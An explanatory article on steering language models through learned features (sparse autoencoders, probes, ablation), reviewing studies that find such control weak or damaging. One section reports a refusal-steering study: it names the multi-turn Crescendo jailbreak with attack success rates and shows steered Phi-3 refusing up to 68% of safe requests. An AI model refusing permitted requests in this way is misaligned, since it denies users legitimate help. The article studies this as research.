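# Why it is hard to control a language model through its learned features

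## What a learned feature is and how researchers change one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models is a search for features, which are parts of a model's internal state that seem to stand for single concepts, such as a country, a verb tense or a mistake in a line of code. Researchers want to use features both to understand models and to control them. If a feature stands for a concept, changing the feature should change how the model handles that concept. In practice, the effect is often weak, differs between prompts, or comes with other changes.

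Some features fire (have a value above zero) on text about France. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists one whose top tokens (words or pieces of words) include "France", "Antoine", "Quebec" and the Korean and Chinese words for France. Suppose someone switches such a feature off while a model completes the sentence "The capital of France is". If "France" is the right label, "Paris" should become less likely, but it's less clear what should replace it. The model might name another country's capital, or it might stop naming capitals. Its answers about Quebec or the French language might change too, and we couldn't tell from the label whether to count that as a failure.

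*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, with China in place of France. Asked for China's capital, the unaltered model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When the researchers set a group of China features to zero, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (9.5%) and Paris (6%). The model still named a capital, but of the wrong country, which is roughly what one would expect from the label. But the researchers had to change a group of features spread over many layers, which they chose because the features fired together. Written labels would have been a poor guide for choosing features, since in the groups that came from prompts about Spain, no feature's description mentioned Spain.

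### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ at one token position changes at layer $l$ like this:

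$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of the MLP's thousands of neurons computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. Here, "activation" means the stream's whole vector at one layer and one token position, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 2 7B.

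After the last layer the model compares the final vector with an output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result is a score, the logit $z_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{x}$, and the model converts logits to probabilities with

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

To intervene on a feature, an experimenter edits $\mathbf{x}$ at an intermediate layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and looks at how the logits or the generated text change.

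### Concepts as directions

Which part of a 4,096-entry vector is the France part? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took as the basis of their work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet: networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

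where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ says how strongly the concept is present. Two concepts together give the sum of their vectors, and a stronger concept gives a longer one. A feature need not be a single direction, though. Researchers at Anthropic, in a July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, allowed for features with several dimensions and regarded the adding and scaling as the deeper property. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace at all, and leave it to further evidence whether that subspace means anything.

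The hypothesis has considerable support, since simple linear classifiers accurately detect many concepts from activations, and adding vectors to activations often changes behaviour in the expected way. But it can't be relied on as a general law. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending only on how strongly it is added, and a pair of vectors whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. This shows that directions can behave this way, but Hewitt optimised these vectors for the purpose, so the directions researchers ordinarily use may not. Hewitt replies that nobody has said precisely what would make the ordinary directions more natural.

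A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks get round the limit by using directions that are almost at right angles, of which there are vastly more. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The price is interference. Reading concept $i$ off the activation with a dot product, for directions of length one, gives

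$$\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

and the second term is noise from every other concept that happens to be present. It stays small as long as few concepts are present at once.

Superposition was also the leading explanation for polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On this view, a neuron is the wrong unit to study, and researchers first have to decompose the activations into better units.

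In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, seriously challenged that view. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its range. Cammarata estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, much apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons come to detect more things as they learn. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit behind these estimates preliminary, and the exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

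Other studies support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, though they also report some neurons that really are polysemantic. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can also make the same contribution for inputs that look unrelated. For example, one neuron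 adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John.

It is still unclear how much this changes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 as in the smallest. Clean neurons also wouldn't eliminate superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this to happen in the residual stream, where most of the methods below look for features. Another of Shone and Dunlap's results may matter more for control: making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, however readable each one is. Neurons may well turn out to be good features, but they have to pass the same tests as any others.

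### How researchers find a direction

The most widely discussed tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a value for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

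$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. It generally differs from $\mathbf{w}_i$, the direction along which the encoder reads the feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

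The squared term penalizes inaccurate copies. The other term penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Templeton and colleagues used this version. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering the language a model writes in, describes two of them. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $K$ largest values, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes any value below a learned threshold.

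The loss has no term for concepts or for the model's later output. A person or another language model labels a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly a thousand activations for each of a few chosen features, from 0 to 3, by how well the text matched the proposed label. Nearly all the strong activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, while weak ones included other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers found it harder to measure whether the feature fires every time the bridge comes up.

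The reconstruction error, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture, and it can be large. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to about a third of the variance was therefore not captured by any feature.

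A probe is much simpler. Researchers collect activations $\mathbf{x}$ from texts with and without a concept and fit a classifier, usually a linear one, such as $p(\text{France}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ then serves as the concept's direction. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful enough classifier could extract information that the model itself can't easily use.

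A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and it requires no training. If the France texts contain more French words, the vector will partly reflect that difference too, so its quality depends heavily on how well the two sets of texts match. Hewitt considers such averages odd objects in a high-dimensional space and notes that vectors found by gradient descent tend to steer better.

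Other methods choose a feature by its effect on the output. A notable one, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a subspace so that swapping its contents between two inputs produces a desired answer.

### Three ways to change a feature

Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a feature's direction, with length one, and let $a$ be the feature's value on the current input. Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

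$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a\,\mathbf{d}$$

A common variant sets the feature to its average value $\bar{a}$ instead, which means adding $(\bar{a} - a)\,\mathbf{d}$. Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Some researchers instead "clamp" the feature to a fixed value $c$, which is the same operation with $\alpha = c - a$. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the new value from a different input, on which the feature has the value $a_{\text{source}}$:

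$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a_{\text{source}} - a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

In a two-dimensional example, the France direction is $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation on a sentence about France is $\mathbf{x} = (5, 5)$. Reading the feature with a dot product gives a value of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. The interchange uses a sentence about Quebec with the activation $(1, 3)$, for which the same calculation gives 3. To show an effect on the output, the example assumes that no further layers follow and that the output vectors are $(1, 1)$ for the token "Paris" and $(1, 0)$ for the token "Europe".

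| | Activation | Feature value | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (5, 5) | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Ablation to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Steering, α = 5 | (8, 9) | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| Interchange with Quebec | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Each edit moves the activation only along $\mathbf{d}$, but it changes both logits. A change of $\Delta a$ in the feature changes a token's logit by $\Delta a\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{u}_t)$, which here is 1.4 per unit for "Paris" and 0.6 per unit for "Europe". A token's logit stays the same only if its output vector is at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$. In a real model, dozens of nonlinear layers may stand between the edit and the logits, so the effect need not be proportional to the change.

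With an SAE, $a$ is the encoder's value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and $\mathbf{d}$ is the decoder direction. Adding the change to the original activation, as in the formulas above, keeps the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Deng and colleagues instead replace the activation with the decoder's output after the edit, which discards $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ at every layer where they do this.

Interventions also differ in how far they take a model from its normal states. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. No ordinary text puts the model in that state. For this reason, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, relies on interchange interventions, which set a feature to a value it takes on a real input. In one example, the model processes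 "Paris is in the continent of" with a feature set to its value on "Tokyo is a large city". If the model answers "Asia", the feature carries information about the continent. If the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French" under the same swap, the feature separates continent from language.

### From isolation to control

Most evidence for a feature's label comes from the inputs that activate it, while an intervention tests how the rest of the network uses the feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often use evidence about a feature's inputs to justify claims about its effects. But a probe can be highly accurate even when steering along its direction has no reliable effect.

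*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind the practice, which is that if researchers can identify features that represent distinct concepts, they should be able to steer those concepts by changing the features. On this assumption, the France feature responds only to France, so setting it to zero will remove France from the model's answers and change nothing else.

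## What control requires, and how far feature interventions achieve it

"Change nothing else" is a demanding standard, and an intervention can fall short of it in more than one way. Control over a concept has four requirements:

1. The intended change occurs. If someone turns up a France feature, the model brings in France.
2. Other behaviour stays as it was. The model still answers the question and still knows what it knew before.
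3. The text stays coherent.
4. The effect holds on new prompts, at the same setting and without fresh adjustment.

The second requirement is the hardest to check because a model has an unlimited number of other behaviours. Researchers test a sample of them. For example, they measure scores on standard exams or, in RAVEL, check whether changing the model's answer about a city's continent also changes its answer about the city's language.

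An intervention can meet one requirement and fail another, as an example in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows. Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a feature labelled "China" in Google's Gemma 2 9B and asked the model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It replied with a travel guide to Beijing. A language model acting as judge gave the answer full marks for including China, so the intervention met the first requirement. It failed the second because the answer left out Montgomery and got zero for following the instruction. The text was also slightly garbled (it recommended "The Temple of China's Heaven") and scored one out of two for fluency. Someone who only searched the output for "China" would have missed these problems and counted the intervention as a complete success. One answer can't show whether the intervention meets the fourth requirement, but it would fail that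 too if the same setting left China out of an answer about cooking or filled that answer with repeated words.

### Comparisons with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is to prompt the model for what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, using directions found by SAEs and several other methods. It tested two layers of each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, so each concept had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. For methods that need training data, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

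To test steering, the researchers drew ten general instructions for each concept and tried 14 strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the model on the other five. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

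$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. The Beijing guide, with $c = 2$, $i = 0$ and $f = 1$, therefore scores nothing. The table gives averages over the four layers. Its last column shows how well each method detects the concept in a text: it is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing.

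| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six avoided a zero. By the same arithmetic, at least 45% of the prompted answers avoided one. Stronger steering didn't help much, because with every steering method it made the model worse at following the instruction. The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as the best method in the table but hardly steers at all.

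The comparison counts less against features because developers train these models to follow prompts, which gives prompting a large advantage. Wu and colleagues think that the poor SAE results also partly reflect automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the second possibility. They labelled features by matching their activations to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches among features that seemed able to influence the output. On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Some of this gain probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting improved with the new labels too. But features also mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well the output expressed the concept, so better labels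 and selection do seem to matter. The researchers couldn't steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and doubt its usefulness in production.

The judge also made mistakes. With a feature labelled "training" turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave it zero on whether it included the concept. Scores like those in the table are therefore noisy, though it would take many such errors to explain the gap between 0.165 and 0.894.

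*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) set a much easier task and still found that prompting worked better than the interventions. It used ten simple topics, including chess, coffee, snow and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Another Llama model rated how grammatical, consistent and relevant each text was, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

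The study compared SAE features, probes and steering vectors (here, differences in means) with two "lens" methods. The logit lens treats the output vector of each token as a feature, so it has a ready-made feature for "yoga". The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction. Because every method has its own scale for strength, the researchers compared them by the relative size of the edit,

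$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activation and $\mathbf{x}'$ the edited one. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits than the lenses to get the topic word into the text. The two lenses succeeded in roughly 50% and 60% of cases while keeping coherence close to normal (within one standard deviation of the unedited average), and the other methods had a worse trade-off. In the three models that can follow instructions, a plain request to talk about the topic beat all of them. (GPT-2 can't follow such a request.)

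The outputs illustrate the trade-off. When the researchers steered Gemma with an SAE feature for yoga at a good strength, it wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted "was a yoga class in a tree". At the highest strength, it wrote that its favourite museum was "the Hat yoga practice sequence", followed by "a sequence that is a sequence that is a sequence". Every method produced this kind of repetition when the researchers increased the strength enough.

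The lenses had an advantage here because success meant producing a particular word, and their features are words. They are less useful for concepts that no word captures. Bhalla and colleagues also tested religious speech, gendered language and writing in French, but couldn't use the logit lens for French at all. Prompting again generally performed best, and no other method worked consistently across models and concepts. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compares Goodfire's Auto Steer tool with prompting, reports the same difficulty in keeping steered text coherent.

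Later work hasn't removed the trade-off between control and fluency. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) describes NeuroSteer, a method that amplifies SAE features to change the sentiment of a text. In GPT-2 small, it made 99.0% of continuations of negative prompts positive, but the text had a perplexity of 86. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A prompt-based method had a perplexity of 37 but made only 15% of continuations positive. A stronger NeuroSteer setting increased the success rate by just 0.2 points and raised perplexity to 126. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity stayed roughly the same, at 15 to 16, but the share of positive continuations rose only from 41% to 59%.

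### Side effects on what the model knows

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They found fewer than 100 candidate SAE features by looking at which ones fired while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped candidates to high values on a sample of 250 test prompts and chose the feature that raised refusals most reliably, rather than choosing by label.

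The table compares steering at two clamp values against no steering and against a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to consider safety. Wild Guard is a set of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo is an attack that works towards a harmful answer over several turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

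| | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

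The feature clearly affects refusal, including for kinds of harm unrelated to Molotov cocktails. It also meets the fourth requirement fairly well. The extra refusals of safe requests are unwelcome but not surprising. The benchmark results are harder to explain. At the higher setting, Phi-3 lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics, yet the researchers found no case in which it had refused a benchmark question. It gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often.

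O'Brien and colleagues tested whether refusal might be a special case, because safety training ties it to so much else. They turned up a feature for Western philosophy instead, and accuracy fell even further in some tests. The steered model also credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B gave a milder version of the original result. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests rose from 60% to 80%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. The researchers suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. That would spare ordinary users most of the damage, but it wouldn't make the feature more selective.

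Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had more encouraging results with social bias. The researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a "sweet spot" between strengths of −5 and 5 where MMLU scores hardly changed. Turning up a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a bias benchmark. According to a summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, this feature reduced bias along nine social dimensions without harming the text, but steering sometimes had off-target effects.

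The "sweet spot", the range of steering strengths that leaves a model's exam score stable, is weaker evidence of control than it seems. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that a stable score doesn't show whether steering a feature has the intended effect. A feature with almost no effect on the model would also leave the score stable. Steering counts as control only if the intended change and the stable score occur at the same strength.

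Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to replicate Anthropic's steering results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. The basic demonstration worked. They found a coffee feature in layer 18 that fires on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. When they turned it down, the ending of another sentence changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Features for sadness, for hypothetical phrases such as "would have" and for lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

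Other features had unintended effects. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also removed the word "exposure" from a text on photography. Setting a tennis feature to a strength of 1 changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer. The model named tennis only at a strength of 2, and it then went on to list other sports.

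It would also be hard to choose the right feature in advance. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the model whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in different layers, had exactly the same label but steered the model differently. Useful steering strengths ranged from about 2 to 15 depending on the feature. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaos and steering in late layers did little, so the middle layers worked best. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The researchers argue that anyone relying on steering for safety should worry about even a few failures that are this easy to find.

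### Where interventions succeed

The best-known success is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. After publishing the research, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says that the model's replies "begin to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge". When the programmer Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables", as he reports in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*.

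This is strong evidence that the feature has a causal role in what the model says about the bridge. The change is large and specific, and it appears on prompts that have nothing to do with San Francisco, so the intervention does well on the first and fourth requirements. The text is also mostly readable. But the intervention fails the second requirement, because the bridge turns up in answers where nobody wants it. The demonstration also provides little evidence about the feature at everyday strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature fires, the text usually isn't about the bridge. The label fits the feature when it is strongly activated, as it was in the public version.

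Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, came closer to practical control. They trained a classifier to tell from a short biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every example correctly by detecting gender. They wanted to make it stop using gender without showing it any male nurses or female professors.

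The researchers first estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. For a feature with value $a$ on input $\mathbf{t}$, they used the indirect effect of setting it to zero,

$$\text{IE} = m(\mathbf{t} \mid do(a = 0)) - m(\mathbf{t}) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $m$ is the classifier's loss and $do(a = 0)$ stands for the ablation. Computing this exactly requires a separate run for every feature. The approximation on the right uses the slope of the loss instead, so it covers many features at once. (The researchers used a slower, more accurate version where this one was unreliable.) It gave 67 important features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens that it promoted, and judged 55 and 43 of them irrelevant to the profession. The researchers set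 those to zero and retrained the final classification step on the same biased data.

They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer predicts the answer.

| | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
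|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, features removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, features removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, which reached 93.0% and 95.0% accuracy. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used the balanced data to find the ones most responsible for the gender bias, because those neurons also helped to identify the profession. Without retraining, the Gemma classifier was right only half of the time on its worst group, which shows that the features didn't perfectly separate gender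 from profession either.

The third success concerns a single, well-understood task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which attention heads do this and what information passes between them: the name of the recipient, the name of the giver, and which of the two comes first. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this knowledge to build features by hand. The feature for a recipient called Mary is the average output of an attention head on sentences with that recipient, minus its average on all the sentences:

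$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h} \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}]$$

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researchers replaced the head's output $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Anna}}$. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did when they inserted the real output from a sentence about Anna. They used these supervised features as the standard and tested whether an SAE could match it by removing one feature and adding another. They also measured how much of the original vector each edit removed, because an SAE could otherwise score well by overwriting everything, including the giver's name and the word order.

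Basic SAEs did much worse than the handmade features, but two newer designs, gated SAEs and especially Top-K SAEs, were competitive with them. This shows that SAE training can produce features that support precise edits without being given the names of the attributes. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had trained these SAEs on sentences from this one task and set the Top-K version to use three features at a time, the same as the number of attributes in the task. The SAEs also did best when a search picked whichever features brought the vector closest to its target, regardless of what those features seemed to mean. Basic SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task.

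*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, gives a more recent example. A Qwen3 model had unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer. *Qwen-Scope* looked for the features most active in the faulty text, found one for the Chinese language, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. The paper presents this as a case study, so it shows that such a repair is possible but not how often it works.

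### What separates the successes from the failures

Choosing features by their effects helps, but it isn't enough. Marks and colleagues relied on measured effects, and Makelov and colleagues got their best results by searching directly for the right edit. Many of the failures on Llama 3.1, by contrast, came from trusting a feature's label. But O'Brien and colleagues also chose their refusal feature by its effect, and it still ruined the model's performance in mathematics. Their selection method tested only whether refusals went up, not what else changed.

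The kind of edit also seems to matter. The classifier experiment removed features, and the name experiment replaced one value with another that occurs in real sentences. The refusal and Golden Gate experiments held a feature at a high value throughout the text, whether or not it was relevant. These edits visibly affect the output on almost any prompt, which makes them good demonstrations, but they can also interfere with the model's other behavior in more places.

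However, part of the difference comes from the tasks and tests the researchers chose. A classifier with two possible answers can't become incoherent, and a test of one predicted name can't reveal damage to the model's knowledge of history. Marks and colleagues only wanted a classifier, so they had no need to check whether Gemma could still write normally without its 43 gender-related features. Makelov and colleagues checked that their edits left the other two attributes alone, but didn't check for effects outside the task. So the successes meet the second requirement within a narrow area, but nobody measured whether they meet it more broadly.

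These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in the model, the SAE, the number of features and the size of the change. An easy first step would be to remove the 43 features from Gemma 2 2B and run MMLU. If the score held up, the gentler kind of edit would explain much of the classifier's success, but if it fell, the narrowness of the original test would explain more of it.

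## A feature that detects a concept may not cause it

Researchers usually find features by looking at how their values vary with a concept, then try to control the model by changing those values. But the later layers may depend on another part of the activation that varies in the same way, in which case changing the feature won't change the output. This can happen even when the feature correlates perfectly with the concept.

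### An example with two coordinates

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal on every natural input, perhaps because an earlier layer writes the same information in two places. The output depends only on the second:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = x_2$$

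A researcher who doesn't know this fits a linear probe to the first coordinate. The probe has a slope of 1 and predicts the output without error. But raising $x_1$ by 1 doesn't change the output, although the probe predicts an increase of 1. The table compares this model with a second one, whose output depends only on $x_1$.

| | Activation | Output if the model uses $x_2$ | Output if the model uses $x_1$ |
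|---|---|---|---|
| Natural input | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Another natural input | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| The same input after adding 1 to $x_1$ | (6, 5) | 5 | 6 |

The models differ only in the last row, which no natural input produces. Infinitely many other models also fit the natural data. For any number $t$, the function $x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$ fits because $x_1 = x_2$ on every natural input, and the edit changes its output by $t$. More natural data can't distinguish these models, so the researcher has to make an edit or look inside the model at how the output depends on each coordinate.

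### When natural data can't settle the effect of an edit

The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which natural activations differ from one another. In the example, $V$ is the diagonal line along (1, 1). Choose a natural activation $\mathbf{x}_0$ and any vector $\mathbf{z}$ at right angles to $V$, and define an alternative model

$$F_{\mathbf{z}}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{z} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_0)$$

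On natural activations the added term is zero, so $F_{\mathbf{z}}$ gives the same outputs as $F$. But the average effect of an edit with average $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ differs between $F_{\mathbf{z}}$ and $F$ by $\mathbf{z} \cdot \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$. If any part of $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ lies outside $V$, some choice of $\mathbf{z}$ makes the effect arbitrarily large in either direction. Correlations, differences between class averages, statistical tests and probe weights are all computed from natural activations and outputs, so they cannot determine even the sign of the effect.

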